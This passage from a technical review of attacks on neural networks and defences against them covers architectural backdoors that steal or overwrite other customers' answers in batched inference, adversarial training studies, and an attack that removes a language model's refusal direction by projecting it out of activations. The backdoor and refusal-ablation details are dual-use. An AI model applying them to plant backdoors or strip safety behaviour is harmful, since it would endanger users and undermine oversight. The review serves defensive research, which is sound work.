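Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, used altered graphs to attack other customers. When a server batches requests, each answer should depend only on its own request. They deliberately broke this rule by adding a few operations that copy data between places in the batch. Mixture-of-experts overflow also breaks it, but by accident.

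The attacker supplies the altered model, waits for someone to deploy it, and then sends an ordinary request that starts with a trigger phrase. One version of the backdoor gives the attacker a copy of the answer to another customer in the same batch. Another replaces that customer's answer with the attacker's. Both always work once the trigger is active, because they only copy numbers. The attacker doesn't choose who else is in the batch, so targeting a particular person is hard.

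A third version steers the other customer's answer by changing the weights of one or two layers while the trigger is present. Küchler and colleagues tested it on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With the best choice of layers, it made the models refuse a request every time, and repeat the customer's prompt in the answer in 93% to 100% of cases. The copying attacks can steal only answers, so they can steal the prompt if the model repeats it there.

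Their remedy is an information-flow analysis, which proves from the graph alone whether requests can mix:

1. Give each user's part of the input a number as its label.
2. Follow the labels through every operation, and record the lowest and highest label that could have influenced each result.
3. Check the outputs. If the lowest and highest labels are equal, only one user's data could have affected that output. If they are, say, 2 and 5, the graph may leak.

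Küchler and colleagues ran the analysis on 1,680 model files from the Hugging Face website. It proved 361 of them safe, found leaks in 269, and did neither for the other 1,050. The analysis needs a rule for every operation and tensor sizes that don't depend on the data, and many files don't meet these conditions.

The 269 leaks seem to be unintentional. They come from dynamic quantisation, which converts activations to 8-bit integers while the model runs. The software spreads the 256 available values evenly between the lowest and highest activations in the whole batch. If one user's activations run from −1 to 1 and are processed alone, an activation of 0.5 is stored as about 0.502. If another user's request in the same batch produces an activation of 10, the steps become wider and the 0.5 is stored as about 0.518, which slightly changes the first user's computation. Küchler and colleagues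 expect this leak to be hard to exploit, and operators can avoid it by computing the range separately for each request.

A proof of safety holds only for the input size that the analysis examined, because a backdoor could activate at another size. The proof also depends on the compiler and the rest of the server working correctly, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing or backdoors that act within a single request. For example, the checkerboard classifier would pass the analysis, because each of its answers depends only on one user's picture.

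### Cases outside research

As of July 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed an architectural backdoor attack outside research, according to the survey by Childress and colleagues. The closest cases come from Guardian, a commercial scanner that examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models. The warnings cover many kinds of problem, and some concern graphs that look like architectural backdoors, such as a public file called SoccerTwos.onnx. No public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them, and Childress and colleagues treat these files only as suspicious.

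Attackers have used model files and machine-learning software to spread ordinary malware. The survey mentions infected models on Hugging Face in 2024 and a hijacked component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in 2022. Those incidents show that attackers can reach users this way, but the malware attacked the user's computer, not the model's answers. The physical bit flips in GPUHammer and GPUThor all took place on machines that the researchers owned or rented for their tests.

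### Why a correct computation can still be fooled

A customer of a remote service can't inspect its memory or graph. Verifiable inference lets the customer check that the service ran the agreed model, without running the model again. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the server sends its answer with a short code that commits it to the activations it computed. The customer then asks for proofs about a few selected layers. A server that changed an activation after committing to it would almost certainly fail the check. Tampering in a layer the customer didn't select may go unnoticed, so the assurance about the final answer is only statistical. On LLaMA2, the scheme added 0.97% to the server's running time, and checking took the customer 0.12% of the time the model needed.

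Checks of this kind test whether the answer y equals f(x; θ), where x is the input the model received and θ the agreed weights. Internal attacks usually make this equation false. In the three-token example, the correct output is +0.33, and masking the first token changes it to −1.00. Repeating the computation with the correct mask gives +0.33, and the mismatch exposes the attack.

The equation still holds for an adversarial input. When the attacker replaces the first word with a synonym, the output is −0.06, and repeating the computation on the altered text gives −0.06 every time. The model's answer is wrong even though the computation is correct. Baser and colleagues require their check to accept every untampered run, whatever the input, so a perfect version would accept every adversarial example.

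The other remedies have the same limit. Error-correcting memory preserves the weights that misclassify an altered photograph of a cat as an "ostrich". A checksum confirms that the weights are the developer's, and an information-flow analysis confirms that no other user influenced the answer. Strengthening these checks would not help, because none of them tests whether the answer is correct.

Signing the input can help. If a camera signs its pictures, for instance, a server can detect changes made in transit. But a signature doesn't help when the attacker is the person sending the picture, or when the camera photographs a scene with an adversarial patch in it.

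Isolation between users stops input-space attacks that reach a victim through shared resources, such as overflow and HijackKV. Stopping HijackKV requires a separate cache for each customer, because the graph analysis assumes that the server handles cached data safely. Isolation does not stop an adversarial document that arrives in the victim's own request.

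## Which training defences carry over between input and internal attacks

Training a model against one kind of attack protects it unevenly against the other. Training on altered inputs barely protects a language model against edited attention masks, and it may make a network more sensitive to damaged weights. Training on altered hidden layers or weights gives image classifiers some protection against altered pixels. Training on random attention masks seems to protect a language model almost completely against word substitutions, but this is probably largely because the test was weak.

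### Training on altered inputs, tested on altered masks

Because words are discrete, adversarial training for language models usually perturbs the word embeddings. FreeLB, a widely used version, searches for a damaging perturbation in a few gradient steps and trains on the result of every step. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, give the search a second goal. Their method, CreAT, looks for a perturbation that raises the loss and also changes what the encoder (the stack of transformer layers) passes to the small classifier on top:

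maximise L(x + δ) − τ · cos(h(x), h(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the text's embeddings and h(x) is the encoder's output. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The weight of the second goal is τ, and τ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training.

The second goal exists because the perturbations in ordinary adversarial training often fool only the classifier on top of the encoder. On HellaSwag, they changed the encoder's output no more than random noise did, and training on them lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered questions from 39.4% to 36.0%, while CreAT raised it to 40.5%. FreeLB and CreAT also help with some altered texts. On a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the passages, FreeLB raised BERT's F1 score from 65.7 to 67.4, and further pre-training with CreAT raised it to 69.5.

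Neither method protects much against HackAttend, the gradient-guided search for damaging attention masks. Liong and colleagues ran it on BERT models trained in four ways, one of which was their own defence, S-Attend, which masks attention at random during training. The table gives HackAttend's success rates in per cent.

| Training | ReClor, 1% masking | ReClor, 0.1% masking | DREAM, 1% masking | DREAM, 0.1% masking |
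|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 91.2 |
| FreeLB | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 88.3 |
| CreAT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| S-Attend | 100.0 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 85.1 |

The 0.1% columns may be mislabelled. In another test at 0.1% masking, Liong and colleagues report 100% for the ordinary ReClor model, not 99.6%. The two figures for ordinary training, 99.6% and 91.2%, match their results for 1% masking limited to 36 heads. If all four models were tested in the same setting, the comparison between defences still holds.

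One reason for the failure may be that perturbing embeddings barely changes attention. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, found that a model kept attending to the same words when the training methods FreeLB and SMART perturbed its embeddings. Training with either method therefore gives a model little exposure to disrupted attention.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues found that CreAT changed BERT's attention weights clearly more than ordinary adversarial training did, yet HackAttend still flipped every correct answer on ReClor. A change to a word's embedding affects all the heads together, so even CreAT never trains the model with just one connection cut. Thin margins may also matter, since all these models got about half of the ReClor questions wrong before any attack.

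### Training on random masks, tested on altered text

S-Attend randomly blocks each attention entry in every head with probability α during training. Liong and colleagues considered training on HackAttend's masks but decided against it because storing a separate mask for every layer and head would slow training or take up too much space.

They tested the result on texts altered by TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The table shows percentage accuracy, with S-Attend at its best setting for each task (α = 0.5 for ReClor and 0.2 for DREAM). "Augmentation" means training on texts that TextFooler had altered.

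| Training | ReClor, unaltered | ReClor, TextFooler | ReClor, BERT-Attack | DREAM, unaltered | DREAM, TextFooler | DREAM, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 19.3 | 3.8 |
| FreeLB | 50.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| CreAT | 49.0 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 65.0 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| Augmentation | 47.8 | 47.4 | 47.8 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 54.1 |
| S-Attend | 52.8 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 |

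S-Attend does about as well as FreeLB. On ReClor, S-Attend leads by 1.2 points under TextFooler, which is probably six questions, since every ReClor accuracy is a multiple of 0.2 and this suggests a test set of 500. On DREAM, FreeLB leads by 1.6 points under TextFooler and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. S-Attend has the advantage of not having to search for perturbations, so it adds little computation to training.

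The scores look too good, however, because no known defence for text is that effective against a determined attacker. TextFooler cut the ordinary model's accuracy on ReClor by 51 points but the FreeLB model's by only 0.2, and BERT-Attack did not lower the augmented model's accuracy at all.

The likely explanation is that the attacks never targeted the defended models. Liong and colleagues describe the scores as results on "adversarial augmented test sets", which suggests that they altered the texts once, using the ordinary model, and then gave the same texts to every other model. TextFooler stops as soon as it flips the label, so its changes are usually just enough to fool the model it is attacking. Another model may classify the altered text correctly without being any more robust.

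The three-token example shows how this happens. Replacing the first word with a synonym whose key is 0.6 changes the output from +0.33 to −0.06, which flips the verdict. Suppose retraining raises the query from 2 to 3. The same synonym now gives +0.05, so the retrained model seems to withstand the attack. But an attacker who searches again can use a synonym with a key of 0.5, which gives −0.10.

In an adaptive attack, the tester rebuilds the attack against the defended model, knowing how the defence works. S-Attend changes only the training, so running TextFooler again on the finished model would be a reasonable start. TextFooler needed 1.9 seconds per success on ReClor. At that rate, attacking all 259 questions that the ordinary model got right would take about eight minutes, though failed attempts would take longer.

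A second BERT, trained normally but from a different random seed, would also be a useful control, but Liong and colleagues do not report one. If that model also scored close to 50% on the altered texts, the high scores would be evidence only that the attacks transfer poorly between models.

They seem to have run HackAttend afresh on each model, since they say that S-Attend sometimes increased the number of queries the search needed. The TextFooler texts were reused, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. If the HackAttend figure for ReClor comes from the best S-Attend model, that model keeps about 6.8% accuracy under HackAttend at 0.1% masking, compared with 51.4% on TextFooler's texts. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between masks and words, but part of it must come from comparing a fresh attack with a reused one.

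In the HackAttend results, random training with α = 0.5 taught the model to answer with half of its attention entries missing. A search that nominally cut one entry in a thousand still flipped most of its correct answers.

Liong and colleagues illustrate S-Attend's benefit with the film review "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis". When BERT-Attack replaced "solid" with "hard", the ordinary model's prediction changed to negative, while the S-Attend model's stayed positive. Liong and colleagues attribute this to the S-Attend model's focus on "midlife" and "crisis", but neither word is praise, so that focus hardly explains a positive prediction.

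### Training on the worst attention masks

Adversarial Self-Attention trains on damaging masks instead of random ones. In each layer, Wu and colleagues add a small component that computes a second set of queries and keys from the same hidden vectors and turns their dot products into an attention mask. The component learns to change the model's answer while masking as little as possible, and the model learns to keep its answer unchanged. Reversing the sign of the gradient for the added component lets both learn in the same backward pass. For texts of 512 tokens, training takes about twice as long as usual, which is slightly less time than FreeLB takes with two search steps.

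The main evidence for robustness comes from three sets of deliberately difficult questions. One of them, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. BERT's accuracy rose from 81.7% with ordinary training to 87.7% with ASA, compared with 86.3% for FreeLB and 85.8% for SMART. Masking attention at random reached 86.1%, so about three quarters of ASA's gain doesn't depend on choosing the masks well. ASA's lead over FreeLB is only 1.4 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.8 to 1.5 points.

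These questions are the same for every model and were not fitted to any one model's errors, so they allow a fairer comparison than TextFooler texts generated against another model. But they measure how well a model handles hard questions and don't test whether it resists an attacker who searches for its weak points.

The obvious test would be to run HackAttend on a model trained with ASA. Liong and colleagues borrowed ASA's idea of ranking mask entries by gradient, but they didn't attack a model trained with it. ASA cut the most connections in the lowest layers, while HackAttend's successful masks on the multiple-choice tasks were most often in the last layer. ASA training may therefore disrupt attention least where HackAttend most often succeeds.

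Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, had earlier perturbed the attention scores themselves. At each training step, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to the scores, just before the softmax, and added

r = ε · g / |g|

This is the most damaging change of length ε if the loss is roughly linear nearby. A second version scales the change to each word's score by how much that score differs from the others, which sharpens the contrast between words. The models were recurrent networks that read a text word by word and combine the results with one attention step, so the findings may not apply to transformers.

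The second version gave the best results on nearly all the tasks, but random noise often did nearly as well. On film reviews, the F1 score rose from 79.3 with ordinary training to 81.9 with random noise, 81.7 with the basic attack and 82.2 with the second version. Perturbing word embeddings instead raised it only to 79.6. The second version had a larger advantage over random noise on a synthetic task that requires combining two facts, with 85.4% accuracy compared with 80.6%.

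Random and adversarial changes differed most clearly in their effect on the attention weights. On the film reviews, the correlation between a word's attention weight and the gradient of the answer with respect to that word rose from 0.65 to 0.88 with the second version, but fell to 0.53 with random noise. Kitada and Iyatomi present the method as a way to make attention robust, but they measured accuracy only on unaltered texts with unaltered attention. The results are good evidence that perturbing attention improves ordinary accuracy, but they don't measure how the models would perform under attack.

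### Latent adversarial training

The evidence is stronger for images. Kumari and colleagues began with classifiers that already had adversarial training on pixels and found their hidden layers still fragile. Their remedy, latent adversarial training, continues the training for a few more passes through the data. For each batch of images:

1. Find damaging pixel changes with projected gradient descent, and compute the loss on the altered images.
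2. Feed the unaltered images through the lower part of the network to get their hidden vectors.
3. Set a budget for the hidden layer in proportion to how far adversarial images move its activations.
4. Find damaging changes to the hidden vectors within that budget, again with projected gradient descent, and compute the loss.
5. Combine the two losses, and update the weights to reduce the total.

The best results on CIFAR-10 came from a weight of 0.2 on the pixel loss and 0.8 on the hidden-layer loss. The table compares this method with the same amount of extra training on altered pixels alone, and with a version that adds random noise to the hidden layer. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs in nine broad classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the first three columns of figures show accuracy under attack.

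| Data | Pixels only | With random hidden noise | Latent adversarial training | Unaltered images, pixels only | Unaltered images, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 27.0 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| SVHN | 54.6 | 54.7 | 60.2 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.5 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

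Random noise made almost no difference on four of the five sets, so the gains come from choosing damaging changes. These gains fit the one-way result that if the upper part withstands hidden changes, it also protects against input changes. The training seems to make the upper part safer, but doesn't prove that it is safe.

The figures are for the layer that worked best on each data set, which could exaggerate the benefit. On CIFAR-10, however, picking one of four layers at random at each training step still gave 53.5% accuracy under attack. The quality of the search mattered more than the choice of layer. Accuracy reached only 48.8% when training used a single gradient step on the hidden layer instead of projected gradient descent.

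Kumari and colleagues computed the pixel changes separately for each defended model. Increasing the search from 10 steps to 100 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 53.8% to 53.0%. They also checked for a common problem, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without making the model more robust. In that case, attacks that don't use the model's gradients should succeed more often than those that do. The model with latent adversarial training also did better than the model trained only against pixel changes when faced with two attacks that only query the model, and with adversarial images made using another model. Useless gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, though stronger attacks may still exist.

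### The Latent Attack

The Latent Attack, from the same study, is meant to exploit the fragile hidden layers through the pixels. It alternates several times between finding a damaging change in the hidden layers and adjusting the pixels, within the usual budget, to reproduce that change.

The attack was about as strong as ordinary projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It left accuracy at 47.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.41% for the ordinary attack, and at 22.87% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.01%. It was stronger on handwritten digits, where it left accuracy at 90.8%, compared with 92.5%.

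This modest result is consistent with the fact that many of the hidden-layer changes that fool the upper part of the network can't be produced by any small change in the pixels, so the second stage can only approximate them. Although fragility generally increased with depth, the attack worked best when it targeted the first or second layer sampled, presumably because hidden vectors close to the input are easier to imitate by changing pixels. The CIFAR figures match those of classifiers trained on pixels alone, so they don't show how well latent adversarial training holds up against this attack.

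### Failures that the training did not anticipate

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) train a model against changes to its hidden layers to try to fix problems that nobody has found yet. They reason that some failures are hard to find by searching inputs but easier to trigger from inside the model. They explicitly exclude attackers with access to the hidden layers.

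They planted backdoors in each model by adding poisoned examples to its training data. They then trained it further on clean data, using one of three methods, which made damaging changes to the input (or to the embeddings, for text), damaging changes to a hidden layer, or random changes to that layer. They tested the models with unfamiliar attacks and the planted triggers. Because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for robustness, they drew a curve through the best combinations of the two that each method achieved and compared the areas under the curves.

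On ImageNet photographs, latent adversarial training improved the area 68% more than pixel-based training did, both for 18 unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the picture, and about 1% in both tests of a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries.

Latent adversarial training removed backdoors from Llama-2-7B better than embedding-based training when the clean examples came from one collection of conversations, but worse when they came from another, although the backdoors were the same.

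The curves show the best results from many training runs, selected after testing. A developer who doesn't know which failures to expect can't choose a layer, a budget and a stopping point in this way. Casper and colleagues themselves found latent adversarial training less predictable and harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training.

Pixel-based adversarial training made most of the image classifiers more vulnerable to the 18 unfamiliar attacks. In Llama-2-7B, all three methods, including training with random changes, sometimes strengthened the planted backdoors. A developer who tests a defence only against the attack used in training would miss both effects.

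### Attacking a hidden layer after latent training

Since Casper and colleagues didn't test resistance to internal attacks, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, did so with the same code. The attack removes a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It first averages the activations in layer 14 over 100 harmful requests and over 100 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a "refusal direction" r. While the model runs, the attacker replaces every activation vector x, in every layer and for every token, with

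x′ = x − r(r · x)

This deletes the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest. The table shows how often three versions of Llama-2-7B still refused 520 harmful requests when the attack used each model's own refusal direction.

| Training | Requests refused (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 20.4 | 16.9 to 23.9 |
| With adversarial training on embeddings | 38.1 | 33.9 to 42.3 |
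| With latent adversarial training | 16.9 | 13.7 to 20.1 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to this attack. But the difference from standard training could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that the training didn't help. The advantage of embedding-based training is much too large to come from chance in which requests were chosen. This is also a rare case where training near the input helped against an internal attack. However, the study included only one model of each kind, so another training run might rank the methods differently.

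The model with latent adversarial training did look more robust when the attack used the standard model's refusal direction. Testing it only with that direction would have repeated the mistake of testing with second-hand TextFooler texts. A real attacker would compute the direction from the model under attack, because anyone who can edit a model's activations can also read them.

Latent adversarial training seems to have made refusal easier to isolate. Abbas and colleagues took the differences in activations between pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much of the variation lay along the two most important directions. These directions accounted for 74% of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% for the standard model. The refusal direction from the latent adversarially trained model was also the most effective for attacking the other two models.

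This test perturbed only layer 4 in training and then attacked all the layers, so training on more layers might still help. But the result is consistent with the benchmark by Che and colleagues, in which adding latent adversarial training to one unlearning method didn't visibly improve resistance to either prompts or tampering.

### Training on inputs and training on weights

Adversarial training on pixels may make a network less tolerant of damaged weights. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained small networks on handwritten digits and then set a growing share of their weights to zero, as faulty memory might. Adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner than ordinary ones, and the gap became clear above 20% zeroed weights. At 40%, the adversarially trained networks averaged 70.4% accuracy on unaltered digits,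 down from 98.4%.

The standard deviation across the five runs behind that average was 31 points, so the outcome depended heavily on which weights failed. The adversarially trained networks had five extra passes through the data, which may have contributed to the difference. Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes to a position that is good for inputs but easily disturbed by changes in the weights. They cite a 2021 study that found the same trade-off in fully connected networks, which makes the direction of the effect more believable than these five runs alone would.

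But the faults were random and affected a large part of the network. A bit-flip attack changes a few carefully chosen bits, so the study doesn't show that adversarial training makes such attacks easier.

Training against changes to the weights gives some protection against altered inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, sharpness-aware minimisation, which shifts the weights in a damaging direction during training, gave less than half the protection against altered images that adversarial training gave. The protection is lopsided, as one would expect from Ma and Ying's one-way inequality, although Zhang and colleagues call the relation between the two methods a duality.

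*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) combines the two kinds of training. Each step finds damaging pixel changes, shifts the weights to raise the loss on the altered images further, and then trains the network to lower the loss under both changes. Networks trained this way were more accurate under input attacks than networks given adversarial training alone. Changing the weights therefore seems to work better alongside altered images than in place of them.

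Liong and colleagues cite that paper to explain why S-Attend works, but the two methods act on different kinds of weights. The 2020 method perturbs the learned weights, which are the same for every input, while S-Attend blocks attention weights, which the model computes anew for each text. The success of one method is therefore little evidence about the other.

### Training for flipped bits

Training a model with damaged weights works much better when the model is also tested with damaged weights. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) studies how to run neural networks on chips at low voltage, which saves energy but causes random bit errors. If 1% of bits are wrong, about 13.5% of 64-bit blocks contain at least two errors, too many for common error-correcting codes to repair.

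The first measure is to keep every weight within a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, during training. If the weights are stored as small integers scaled to that range, flipping one bit can change a weight by at most about 0.1. The network also has to rely on many weights, because none can be large. The second measure is to flip bits during training, either at random or with an attack.

The attack adapts projected gradient descent to stored bits. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then changes them to values that can be reached from the stored weights within the permitted number of bit flips, with at most one flip per weight. On CIFAR-10, up to 320 such flips pushed the error rate of an unprotected network above 90%, no better than guessing. Training on adversarial flips kept the error rate to 26.2%. Limiting the weights to a narrow range and training on random flips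 also protected the network surprisingly well, whereas training on random masks did not protect well against HackAttend. One likely reason is that the narrow range limits the damage from any single flip, while a masked connection is removed completely however the model was trained.

A budget of 320 flips is generous, since the attacks on real memory chips used far fewer. But CIFAR-10 classifiers are tiny compared with language models, and the results don't show whether the method would protect a model with billions of weights. The results also don't include altered images, so they provide no evidence about protection against adversarial inputs.

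The history of bit-flip defences gives another reason to test defences with adaptive attacks. Stutz and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to protect networks by storing weights in binary form. It withstood its designers' attack, which aimed only to lower overall accuracy, but other researchers soon broke it with a version of the same attack that aimed for particular wrong answers. Stutz and colleagues therefore tested their own defence against both versions. Kumari and colleagues mention similar reversals for defences against altered images, including some that limited the network's Lipschitz constant.

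### The tests compared

In the table, "fresh attack" means the researchers searched for the attack again on the defended model, which is the minimum for an adaptive test.

| Defence | Trained against | Tested against | Result | Fresh attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Changed embeddings | HackAttend on ReClor, 0.1% masking | Attack success 100%, compared with 99.6% undefended | Yes |
| CreAT | Changed embeddings | HackAttend on ReClor, 0.1% masking | Attack success 100%, compared with 99.6% undefended | Yes |
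| FreeLB | Changed embeddings | TextFooler on ReClor | Accuracy 50.2%, compared with 0.8% undefended | Apparently not |
| S-Attend | Random masks | TextFooler on ReClor | Accuracy 51.4%, compared with 0.8% undefended | Apparently not |
| S-Attend | Random masks | HackAttend on ReClor, 0.1% masking | Attack success 87.1%, compared with 99.6% undefended | Yes |
| ASA | Damaging masks | Difficult sentence pairs | Accuracy 87.7%, compared with 81.7% undefended | No, fixed questions |
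| Adversarial training of attention | Changed attention scores | Unaltered texts | Higher ordinary accuracy | No attack |
| Adversarial training on images | Changed pixels | Changed hidden layers | Lower accuracy than under pixel attacks | Yes |
| Latent adversarial training | Changed pixels and hidden layer | Changed pixels, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy 53.8%, compared with 47.1% for pixel training alone | Yes |
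| Latent adversarial training | Changed hidden layer | Removal of the refusal direction | 16.9% of requests refused, compared with 20.4% for standard training | Yes |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | Changed embeddings | Removal of the refusal direction | 38.1% of requests refused, compared with 20.4% for standard training | Yes |
| Adversarial training on images | Changed pixels | Weights set to zero | Accuracy falls sooner than with ordinary training | No, random faults |
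| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Changed weights | Changed pixels, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy 25.4%, compared with 3.4% undefended | Yes |
| Training on adversarial bit flips | Flipped bits | Up to 320 flipped bits, CIFAR-10 | Error 26.2%, compared with more than 90% undefended | Yes |
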